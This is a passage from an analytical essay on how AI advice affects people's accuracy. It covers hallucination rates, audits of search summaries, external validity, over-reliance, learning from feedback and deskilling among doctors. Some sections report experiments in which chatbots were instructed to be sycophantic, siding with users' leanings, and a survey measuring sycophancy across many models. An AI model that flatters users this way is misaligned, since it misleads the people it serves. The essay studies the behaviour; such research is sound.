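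The test's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, can be used to work out the share of all questions that a model got wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% of questions right and about 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 36%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, the highest share on that page, and had a net score of 46. It therefore got about 22% of all questions wrong, which is a hallucination rate of about 69%.

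When an AI declines to answer, people fall back on their alternative. The formula therefore needs a separate term, r, for the share of questions that the AI answers correctly, in place of 1−e:

change in accuracy = a[rF(1−b) − eWb]

With the corrected follow rates, people whose alternative was right half the time would gain about 22 points per consultation from Fable 5.1 and 24 from Gemini 4 Carbon. People whose reference source was right 90% of the time would lose about 6 points with Fable 5.1 and gain 2 to 3 with Gemini 4 Carbon. Whether a model declines to guess matters more than how many answers it gets right when people have good alternatives, and less when they have poor ones.

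Because e covers the questions people actually ask, even the share of all test questions that a model gets wrong does not measure it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it doesn't know, whereas an everyday assistant can often search the web first. Artificial Analysis also keeps the test hard on purpose. In October 2026, it removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, which lowered most scores even though no model had become worse (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

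An audit tests a product as the public sees it. For the New York Times, the AI company Oumi ran more than 4,000 factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA test through Google and checked the AI Overviews, the summaries shown above the search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% were right in October and 91% in February, after Google moved to a newer model. Only 39% were both right and fully supported by the sources they cited. This lower figure matters for how well founded people's beliefs are, but it isn't an accuracy rate, because an unsupported statement can be true.

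A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA does not represent what users search for and that its answer key contains errors. Oumi replied that Google's models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on a version with checked answers. That reply addresses the answer key but not the choice of questions. Answers can also go out of date. Yazan and colleagues note that Suriname had the most forest per person when they ran their experiment, but that Guyana has since overtaken it.

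News coverage soon extrapolated from the audit. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, applied the 9% error rate to Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and estimated about 225 billion false or misleading summaries. Nine percent of 5 trillion is 450 billion, so the estimate fits only if about half of all searches produce a summary. It also assumes that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions, and it counts summaries, not false beliefs. If people would have been right 60% of the time without the summaries and follow advice at the corrected rates, the 90 wrong summaries in every 1,000 would replace about 32 right answers with wrong ones, and the 910 right summaries would correct about 309 wrong answers.

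A sample of real conversations is the closest available source for e. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, shows that 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one major false claim, compared with 4.8% for the newer gpt-5-thinking. Counted by claim, the figures were 12.9% and 4.5%. Counting by response is better if a person takes away one overall answer, and counting by claim is better if they take away several separate facts. Both models are now old, so these figures are more useful as evidence of how quickly e can change than as estimates of its current value.

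Shaw and Nave's chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and their instructions made it give wrong answers more than twice as often as GPT-4o did in real use. The table shows the formula's results for both of OpenAI's figures and for the experiment's own error rate, using a consultation rate of 54% and the corrected follow rates.

| AI error rate | Change in accuracy if the alternative is right 45.8% of the time | Change in accuracy if the alternative is right 90% of the time |
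|---|---|---|
| 50% (the experiment) | +5 points | −12 points |
| 21% (GPT-4o in real use) | +17 points | −2 points |
| 5% (gpt-5-thinking in real use) | +23 points | +3 points |

The table holds the follow rates fixed, although people would probably trust an AI less if it were wrong half the time.

Reports from users are a less suitable source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes a section on performance in cases that users had flagged. Such cases can show whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate e, because users don't flag ordinary right answers or the errors they don't notice, which are the ones that matter for over-reliance.

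### How often people ask

Companies' usage logs record what people did, so they don't depend on memory. Yazan and colleagues cite Chatterji and colleagues (2025), who reported that about 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT at least weekly and that about a quarter of the queries sought information. These figures don't give the consultation rate, which is the share of all the questions people face that they take to an AI, because a log contains only the questions they asked it. Someone who asks ChatGPT three factual questions a week has a consultation rate of 10% if 30 such questions came up and 1% if 300 did. One company's log also misses other chatbots and the summaries in search engines, which people see without asking for them.

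Researchers can instead record all of a person's browser activity, as Yazan and colleagues did. This captures several sources at once, but only for people who agree to it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may use AI differently when they know they are being logged, and that volunteers may not resemble everyone else.

Surveys can ask about every source people used and about the times they used none, but people seem to misjudge their own use. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave 498 American adults four short tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist, with an optional chatbot on the page. A separate group read the tasks and said whether they would rather do them alone or with AI. This group chose AI for 33% of the tasks, but the people who did the tasks used it for 47%. The gap was widest on the easier tasks, where the figures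 were 20% and 38%. On five of the tasks, an average of about 2% of people expected to use AI, but between 21% and 54% of those who did the tasks used it.

The experiment compared two groups, so it does not show that any individual misjudged their own behavior. The stated figure is also a preference, which is not quite a prediction. The chatbot was directly below the answer box, making it easier to reach than in most of daily life, and a single message counted as use even if it was only to check an answer. The 47% is therefore not an estimate of how often the population consults chatbots. The result is better evidence that stated preferences understate use, particularly for trivial questions. If a survey found 33% and the true rate were 47%, an estimate based on the survey would have the right sign but be about 30% too small.

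People also overestimated how much time AI saves. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without AI and compared the results with other people's predictions. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds per task, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the easier tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower. Writing the request took longer than reading the reply. People expected much smaller savings from a highly intelligent person's help, so the optimism seems to be specific to AI.

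There was little accuracy to gain on these tasks either. The researchers discarded wrong or careless answers, which made up 4.7% of those from people working alone and 2.3% of those from people with AI. Accuracy without AI was therefore about 95%, and even a perfect AI could have added only about 5 percentage points. If people consult AI because they expect it to save time, they will often consult it on questions they could have answered correctly themselves. A high consultation rate then changes accuracy less than the same rate on difficult questions would.

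The rate also depends on what people have just done. In a third experiment, people who had to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had to do the first two alone. A single measurement may therefore reflect how the session began as much as any stable preference.

### Which questions people ask

Every rate in the formula refers to the questions people ask the AI, which are not a random sample of all questions. In the first experiment by Yu and colleagues, people used AI on 57% of the harder tasks and 38% of the easier ones. Alternative accuracy is therefore probably lower on the questions people ask the AI than on questions in general, which raises the break-even. However, questions that are hard for people are often hard for the AI too, so the AI error rate may also be higher.

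People who consult the chatbot may also differ from those who don't. In Study 1, participants who enjoyed effortful thinking consulted it less. If those who did consult it were worse at the puzzles, their accuracy without it would have been below the comparison group's 45.8%, and the follow rates of 85% and 59% would need correcting again. An experiment could avoid this problem by letting people submit questions to the AI, withholding its answers from a random half of them, and recording what that half answer on their own. Their accuracy would give b for the people who consult the AI and the questions they ask it about.

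A common mistake is to take the AI's error rate, e, from one set of questions and people's success rate without it, b, from another. Google's summaries have a 9% error rate on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions. Combining that with a 95% success rate for everyday searches suggests that the summaries make people less accurate. But with the corrected follow rates, that would be true only if people could answer more than about 94% of SimpleQA questions without the summaries, which is unlikely.

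AI errors also cluster on certain topics, such as the obscure details in the film study. Suppose 90% of people's questions are about well-documented matters, on which the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the alternative is right 60% of the time. The other 10% are about local matters, such as the rules of their workplace, on which the AI is wrong half the time and a colleague would be right 90% of the time. The overall AI error rate is then 6.8%. With the corrected follow rates, people gain about 27 points per consultation on average but lose about 22 on the local questions.

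If AI errors fall mainly on questions that people would also have got wrong, the loss is smaller because there are fewer right answers to displace. But the AI's right answers then fall more often on questions that people could have answered anyway, so the gain shrinks as well. If F and W are equal, the two changes cancel exactly, and if F is larger than W, the net benefit is slightly smaller than before.

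## Adjusting for other people, tasks and AI systems

Even with realistic error and consultation rates, the formula still uses follow rates measured in volunteers who solved particular puzzles with one chatbot. Whether those rates apply to other people, tasks and AI systems is a question of external validity, meaning how far a causal finding holds beyond the original study. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides it into four dimensions: people, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Shaw and Nave's experiments differ on all four from what a typical claim about society covers.

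| Dimension | In the experiments | In a claim about a population |
|---|---|---|
| People | Volunteers, in a laboratory or online | All adults, including those who seldom use AI |
| Treatment | GPT-4o, instructed to be wrong half the time | The assistants people use now |
| Outcome | A right answer to a puzzle | True beliefs about health, money or the news |
| Context | One session, with a chatbot beside each puzzle | Home or work, with other sources at hand |

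Changing the task usually affects more than one dimension. Moving from puzzles to medical questions changes the outcome, and also changes the treatment, because the AI makes different mistakes on medical questions.

Egami and Hartman define external validity relative to a stated target, since no experiment's results hold for every population and purpose. Anyone making a claim about "society" therefore has to specify whose accuracy they mean, on which questions and with which AI systems. Researchers are rarely this specific. Of the experimental studies published in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019, only 11% formally analyzed external validity in the main text, and none discussed the conditions under which generalizing would be credible.

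### Reweighting the people

The standard correction for differences between people is to estimate the effect separately for each type of person, then average the results using the target population's shares. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate it with a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. They call the calculation a transport formula:

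P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The variable z is the type of person, such as an age group. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y among people of type z in the experiment when they receive treatment x. The "do" means that researchers assigned the treatment rather than letting people choose it. P\*(z) is the share of type z in the target population, and Σ_z means adding up over all types. The effect of the treatment is the formula's result with the treatment minus its result without it.

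Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy by 25 points for people with high trust in AI and by 5 points for people with low trust. In a sample that is 60% high-trust, the average loss is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5, or 17 points. In a population that is 30% high-trust, it would be 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 5, or 11 points.

With two types of people, the correction equals the difference in shares between the sample and the population multiplied by the difference in effects between the types, here 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. An unusual sample therefore biases the estimate only if it differs from the population in something that changes the effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 58.7% of participants had a four-year degree, compared with 33.6% of American adults. If an effect were 10 points larger among graduates, this difference would shift the average by about 2.5 points.

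Averaging should come after the full calculation for each type. Suppose half of a population consults AI on 80% of questions and follows 90% of its wrong answers, while the other half consults it on 20% and follows 50%. Of the questions the AI gets wrong, the first half adopts its answer on 72% and the second half on 10%, an average of 41%. Averaging the rates first gives a consultation rate of 50% and a follow rate of 70%, which multiply to only 35%. This result is too low because the people who consult the AI most often are also the most likely to follow its wrong answers.

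### When reweighting fails

The transport formula assumes that people of the same type respond the same way in both places. Egami and Hartman's version of this condition is that, among people with the same measured characteristics, whether someone took part in the experiment must be unrelated to how strongly the treatment affects them. Crowd workers could violate this condition, because a 30-year-old crowd worker hurrying through tasks may copy the AI more than other 30-year-olds do.

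Weighting can give the wrong answer if it uses a characteristic that is only correlated with the one that changes people's responses. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, age changes the response to treatment, but researchers record language skills and not age. If New Yorkers reach a given skill level at a different age from people in Los Angeles, people with equal skills in the two cities will respond differently.

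The same problem can arise in the trust example if the researchers know people's ages but not their trust. Suppose the sample is half young and half old, and 80% of the young and 40% of the old have high trust. The loss from wrong advice is then 21 points among the young and 13 among the old. Suppose the population is also half young and half old, but only 40% of its young people and 20% of its old people have high trust. Weighting by age changes nothing, because the sample already matches the population on age. The estimated loss is 17 points, while the true loss is 11.

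Weighting by trust itself would solve this only if researchers measured trust before the experiment could affect it. Shaw and Nave measured it after the task, so it is a doubtful weight. The chatbot may have persuaded some participants of wrong answers and also raised their trust, so trust could appear to predict harm even if initial trust made no difference. The population shares would also come from a survey of people who had not just used that chatbot. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple formula is wrong when the treatment changes the weighting variable, because the calculation then needs that variable's distribution after treatment.

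Age, education, previous AI use and trust measured before the experiment are safer variables to reweight by, provided that a population survey asks about them in the same way. Reweighting also needs some participants of every type. An experiment without anyone who avoids AI can't show how such people would respond if their employer introduced it.

### Differences in context

Reweighting participants cannot correct for a difference in circumstances that affects everyone in the experiment. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) study this problem in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*. They use trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households) in six countries to predict its effect on household revenue in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where interest rates, loan sizes and promotion differ. Their model describes each country's lending environment with nine terms, but six countries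 provide only five independent comparisons. The trials therefore cannot determine at least four combinations of the terms, however many households each trial includes.

They propose reporting a range instead of a single figure. The analyst keeps every set of context effects that fits the experiments, adds explicit assumptions about the signs or sizes of those effects, and calculates the lowest and highest result for the target. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding the assumptions one at a time so readers can see how much each narrows the range.

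The same approach works for Shaw and Nave's Study 3, which offered payment and feedback only together. Suppose the target is a setting where people learn whether they were right but are not paid for it. If neither incentive ever makes people follow more wrong answers, the share of wrong answers they follow in this setting lies between 57.7%, the rate with both incentives, and 80.0%, the rate with neither. Adding participants to the same two conditions would make these estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together. Researchers could measure the rate directly by testing a new group with feedback and no payment.

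### Carrying over the sign or the size

Egami and Hartman distinguish between generalizing the size of an effect and generalizing only its sign (positive or negative). Generalizing the sign requires weaker assumptions, and sometimes a theory predicts only the sign. They suggest deliberately varying the people, treatments, outcomes or contexts within a study, then combining the results in a statistical test of how widely the predicted sign holds.

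Wrong AI advice lowered accuracy both on Shaw and Nave's puzzles and in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. The two studies used different questions, models and payments, so it is reasonable to expect wrong advice to lower accuracy in many other settings too. The effect of having access to AI is less stable, because whether access raises or lowers accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong and how accurate people would be without it. A finding that access to AI made people less accurate in one setting therefore does not show that it would do so in another.

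Experts' intuition is not a reliable substitute for testing. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict whether the sycophantic chatbot in their *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* experiment would push people with opposite initial leanings further apart. About 82% expected it to, but the chatbot brought those people closer together. The survey drew attention to sycophancy before asking for predictions, which may have made the wrong answer more likely.

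### The record in other fields

Gregory Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012) used 82 meta-analyses to compare 217 psychological effects measured both in the laboratory and in the field. Laboratory and field effects had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean that laboratory results predicted field results perfectly. However, 14% of the effects went in the opposite direction in the field.

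Results varied greatly between subfields. The correlation was 0.89 in the psychology of work and organizations but only 0.53 in social psychology. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, notes that only two of 71 effects in the psychology of work changed sign, and that a change was nearly ten times as likely in social psychology. Small laboratory effects also changed sign more often than large ones, at about 23% compared with about 3%.

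In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, the difference between right and wrong advice was large (a Cohen's h of 0.81), and the effect of access to the chatbot was small (0.11). If Gregory Mitchell's pattern applies to AI advice, good advice should still beat bad advice outside the laboratory, while small effects like the average gain from access would often reverse. Mitchell compared laboratory and field averages over many studies, so a single experiment would probably predict field results less well.

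Laboratory and field effects would correlate just as highly if every effect were half as large in the field, so a high correlation does not show that effects keep their size. Gregory Mitchell found the same average effect in both settings, 0.17 when expressed as a correlation, but the differences between paired effects had a standard deviation of 0.18. Across 203 pairs from research on work, *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* found an average correlation of 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field. There is therefore no standard amount by which to reduce a laboratory result.

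The choice of which lab and field studies to pair may also influence these figures. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, found a rank correlation of 0.73 in a set of recent social science experiments, but caution that researchers choose such pairs ad hoc, which may distort the correlation.

Nudges, small changes such as a reminder or a simpler letter, have had much larger effects in published academic trials than in government ones. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials in academic journals with all the trials run by two American government "nudge units", 126 of which met the paper's criteria. The academic nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the government ones by 1.4 points.

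DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the academic and government trials to selective publication, which small samples made worse, so the gap doesn't show that effects shrink to a sixth of their size outside academia. Without selective publication, the academic trials would have averaged about 3.6 points (8.7 − 0.7 × 7.3). Most of the remaining difference comes from the kinds of nudges used. For example, academic researchers more often dealt with people in person, while the government units relied more on letters and emails.

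In the working paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), the typical academic nudge had 484 people in its treatment group and the typical government nudge had 10,006. DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to forecast the results. The median forecast for the government trials was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the true figure, but people who design nudges for a living came close, with a median of 1.95.

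Findings on AI over-reliance need correcting for selective publication before any adjustment for a change of setting. Shaw and Nave preregistered their experiments and reported every condition, so dividing their effects by six, or even by two, would be arbitrary. A small experiment without preregistration and with one striking result needs a much larger discount, even for a population exactly like its sample.

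### Testing generalization inside an experiment

Researchers can examine part of the problem before collecting field data. In *How to Examine External Validity Within an Experiment*, Kowalski recommends starting with the data from a single experiment. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is a good model of how to design one for this purpose.

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans online in March 2026 and gave each of them 10 of 30 tasks, such as dividing savings between investments, estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. For some conversations, the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations.

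The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study, so they could not pick those most likely to produce a particular result. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the narrowing was at least marginally significant in only 10. It widened with similar significance in one, which asked how much people would pay for coffee. The effect did not differ significantly between objective and subjective tasks, or between moral and other tasks. These results support generalizing the direction of the effect much better than one result repeated on one kind of puzzle would.

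An average over tasks can still mislead if people choose to use AI where it does the most harm. Suppose AI raises accuracy by 10 points on half of all tasks and lowers it by 10 on the other half. An experiment that gives everyone AI on every task would find no average effect. If people at home use it on 80% of the harmful tasks and 20% of the helpful ones, their accuracy across all tasks falls by 3 points on average.

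To check for this, Conlon and Schwardmann described each task to participants and asked whether they would rather discuss it with the chatbot or save the conversation for a later task. They carried out the choice for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Participants wanted the chatbot more for complex tasks and for tasks with a right answer, and less for moral ones. They found no sign that the chatbot narrowed gaps less on the tasks for which people wanted it.

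Participants chose only which task to discuss, and the number of conversations stayed the same. The experiment therefore does not show who would use AI at all, or how those people differ from people who would never open a chatbot. Everyone assigned to a conversation also had to spend at least two and a half minutes on it.

Heavy users account for much of the AI use in a population, so it also matters whether they are easier to mislead. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than the others did (p = 0.02), which suggests that they are not. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users have learned to discount flattery. This evidence is weaker than that on the choice of tasks, because it comes from one of three comparisons by type of AI use and the other two were not significant. Frequent users may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to their experience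 of AI.

These findings concern convergence, not accuracy, so they don't show that heavy users resist wrong advice. The design would also work for studying over-reliance. Researchers could ask before each question whether the participant wants AI, assign access at random, and compare the harm from wrong advice when participants wanted AI and when they didn't. They could then repeat the comparison for light and heavy users.

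### When the tested system is replaced

Developers often replace an AI model before researchers publish an experiment on it, whereas a drug stays the same between its trial and its prescription. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, psychology and other fields into 33 guidelines, treats such replacement as a central threat to external validity. It advises researchers to keep the model version fixed during a trial and to state the population, task, setting and AI system to which the findings should apply. On this view, a single study is evidence about one specific configuration, not AI in general.

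An old experiment can still be useful if some of its results stay accurate longer than others. The AI error rate goes out of date quickly, but researchers can easily measure it again without participants, as Marcoccia and colleagues did with their film questions. The follow rates describe people, so they may stay accurate longer, but updating them requires a new experiment. They could rise if newer systems make more convincing mistakes.

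Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2 to test how much the model mattered. The ordinary chatbot narrowed gaps by 0.18 standard deviations with GPT-4o and 0.24 with GPT-5.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When instructed to be more sycophantic, GPT-4o still brought people together but GPT-5.2 did not. Models that have similar effects under one set of instructions can therefore have different effects under another, which matters because companies write their own instructions for the products they build on a model.

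To compare models that no participant had used, they also sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and measured what share of the arguments in each reply supported the user's leaning. Within the experiment, this share predicted the effect on people. When it was 10 percentage points higher, convergence was about 0.07 standard deviations weaker. A new model with a share 10 points above the ordinary chatbot's would therefore narrow gaps by about 0.15 standard deviations instead of 0.22.

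About three quarters of the 102 models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. The comparison included leading models as of September 2026, so the result probably does not depend on the age of the two models in the experiment.

Researchers could update an over-reliance experiment in the same way, by putting its questions to current systems and recording how often each system is wrong, how often it declines to answer and how confident its wrong answers sound. The first two figures would go directly into the formula. The third would help only if the original experiment had shown that people follow more wrong answers when the wording is more confident.

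## Allowing for learning, habit and loss of skill

The follow rates used so far come from single sessions, but people use AI systems for years. Experience could teach them when to ignore an AI, and the laboratory figures would then be too high. It could also make consulting the AI a habit, or weaken the skills people need to notice its errors, and the figures would then be too low.

### Learning with and without feedback

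Whether reliance corrects itself seems to depend on whether people learn afterwards if an answer was correct (ground-truth feedback). Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, published in November 2026 as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

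| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Confidence on the last question | Switched if the AI had always been right | Half the time | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 of 420 students | Yes | High | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 of 420 students | No | High | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 of 263 decision-makers | Yes | High | 90% | 55% | – |

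The other students in Experiment 3 saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The participants in Experiment 4 were 386 adults recruited online, some of whom advised others.

In Experiment 3, participants started the last conversation with the right answer and an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Among people whose adviser had been right four times, 67% of those who received feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Among people with a bad adviser, feedback reduced the share who gave up their correct answer from 48% to 21%. Without feedback, the gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, so the adviser's record made no detectable difference.

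People learned how far to trust the adviser in general, which raises or lowers the follow rates for right and wrong answers together. They did respond to the quality of individual answers. In the early conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, the adviser persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people who had resisted its wrong answers did not become more suspicious of it later.

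Trust also began high. In Experiment 1, the adviser that was right half the time persuaded 77% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. Laboratory sessions without feedback may therefore be a good guide to how new users behave but a poor guide to how people behave after catching an AI making many mistakes. Shaw and Nave's finding that people followed fewer wrong answers when given payment and feedback is consistent with this.

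### How many answers people would have to check

Ordinary use seldom provides such feedback. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly ask AI about things they don't know, so they are poorly equipped to notice errors. The results of financial or dietary advice take a long time to appear. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the AI's advice, and many historical or political questions never get a decisive answer.

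Even prompt feedback teaches slowly when errors are rare. Suppose someone believes an AI is right 95% of the time and it is really right 90% of the time. The number of checked answers they need to discover this is

n = [1.96√(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84√(0.90 × 0.10)]² / 0.05² ≈ 185

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). Someone who checks one answer in ten would have to ask about 1,850 questions, which takes about a year at five a day. By then the developer may well have replaced the model. The calculation also assumes the person keeps a perfect tally and checks answers at random. If they check only the answers that look odd, they will miss the plausible errors, which are the ones that mislead people.

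Large differences in accuracy are much easier to detect. Five checked answers are usually enough to distinguish an AI that is right 95% of the time from one that is right half the time. The better system would make two or more errors about 2% of the time, and the worse one 81% of the time. People in an experiment can therefore learn within minutes that an AI is unreliable if it is wrong at least half the time, although the same people might need a year to learn anything useful about a real product.

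Small differences in accuracy can still matter. If people with a 92% accurate alternative followed every answer, they would gain 3 percentage points of accuracy with the 95% accurate system and lose 2 with the 90% accurate one. They would have no practical way to tell which system they had.

### How people update their beliefs about an AI

A standard model treats a person's opinion of an AI as if it rested on a number of imagined past answers. If someone starts with a belief p₀ that carries the weight of S answers, and then sees c right answers and f wrong ones, their new belief should be

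p = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

For example, a person might believe that an AI is right 95% of the time, and give that belief the same weight as 10 checked answers, when the AI is really right 80% of the time. If they then check 10 answers and find two wrong, their belief should fall to (9.5 + 8) / 20, or 87.5%.

Real people change their estimates less than that. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each did 30 trials with a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about pictures. After every trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated its accuracy. Their estimates moved in the correct direction but only about half as far as the model prescribes, so the person in the example would end at about 91%.

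The same team's reanalysis, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), found that this average combines two behaviors. On 67.3% of trials, people did not change their estimate. When they did change it, they moved almost as far as the model prescribes. People round, so they may report the same number after a small change of mind. Still, simulating a population in which everyone learns steadily at half speed would misrepresent these data, which show long stretches without change between sizable corrections.

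Experience with one task also affected the next. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start another with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Someone who has found an AI reliable on grammar may therefore trust it too much on workplace rules, and would need separate feedback on each topic to correct this.

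Publishing accuracy figures may not be an adequate substitute for experience. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who received information about the AI's accuracy had more accurate beliefs about it afterwards, with an average error of 13.8 points instead of 18.4. But they followed its recommendations about as closely as participants without the information did. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's beliefs about accuracy were the main predictor of whether they relied on the AI. But this is a correlation, so correcting a belief won't necessarily change behavior.

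Trust could even rise while the AI stays poor, if people count every unchecked answer as right. Suppose the person in the example asks 100 questions, checks ten and finds two errors. If they count the other 90 answers as right, their belief rises to (9.5 + 98) / 110, or about 98%, although one answer in five is wrong. In Jones and colleagues' Experiment 2, reliance without feedback stayed roughly level, but five conversations are too few to rule out a slow rise.

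### Reliance over weeks and months

Studies that follow people for longer find both rising and falling reliance. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49.3% of students trusted a coding assistant more after first using it in a lecture, and 16.9% trusted it less. After extended use, trust fell for a larger share of students. Programmers get unusually quick feedback because faulty code often fails to run, so programming may be one of the fields where experience corrects early enthusiasm.

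Trust and use can also change in different directions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while both their positive and their negative attitudes toward it weakened. This looks like habit, and a survey of attitudes alone would have missed the increase. However, AI systems also improved during that year, so some of the extra reliance may have been justified, and the study had no comparison group to separate justified reliance from habit.

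*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. Participants came to see AI as more reliable, but they increasingly distinguished between uses, accepting it in professional work and growing more critical of it in other areas. De Jong describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust a planning system over time although they recognized its imperfections. He also warns that prompts designed to make people think before accepting advice may lose their effect as people learn to click through them, as they do with repeated security warnings. If so, an experiment that tests such a prompt once would overstate its long-term benefit.

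The formula uses how often people follow wrong answers at the start and again a year later, and none of these studies measured both. Their findings better support using a range of possible paths for the follow rates than a single rate of change.

### Doctors who work with AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skills after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI for spotting growths in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether doctors used the AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least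 one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The comparison is between two periods, not between doctors with and without exposure to AI, so anything else that changed could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that a heavier workload could itself lower detection. He doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Rates also fell most at the centers where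 they were initially highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period returns to normal.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge these problems but reply that the later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, and that the fall remained after adjustment for patients' sex and age. The cause is still uncertain, because doctors using the AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier 28.4% without it. Lower attention on all days could explain this, but so could busier clinics or a different mix of patients. The rates of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were almost identical in the two periods.

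In a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) observed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
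| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and the effect may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish situation is more relevant to most forecasts about society, since people will keep using AI for some questions and not for others.

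The Norwegian result doesn't exclude a sizable loss either. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would correspond to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their improvement over many months could have hidden some loss. Pedersen and colleagues mention another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but learning could have hidden some loss there too.

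### People who are still learning

Doctors with decades of practice can lose a skill, whereas students may never acquire it. Randomized experiments with learners allow a fairer comparison because some participants practice without AI, but these experiments have produced conflicting results.

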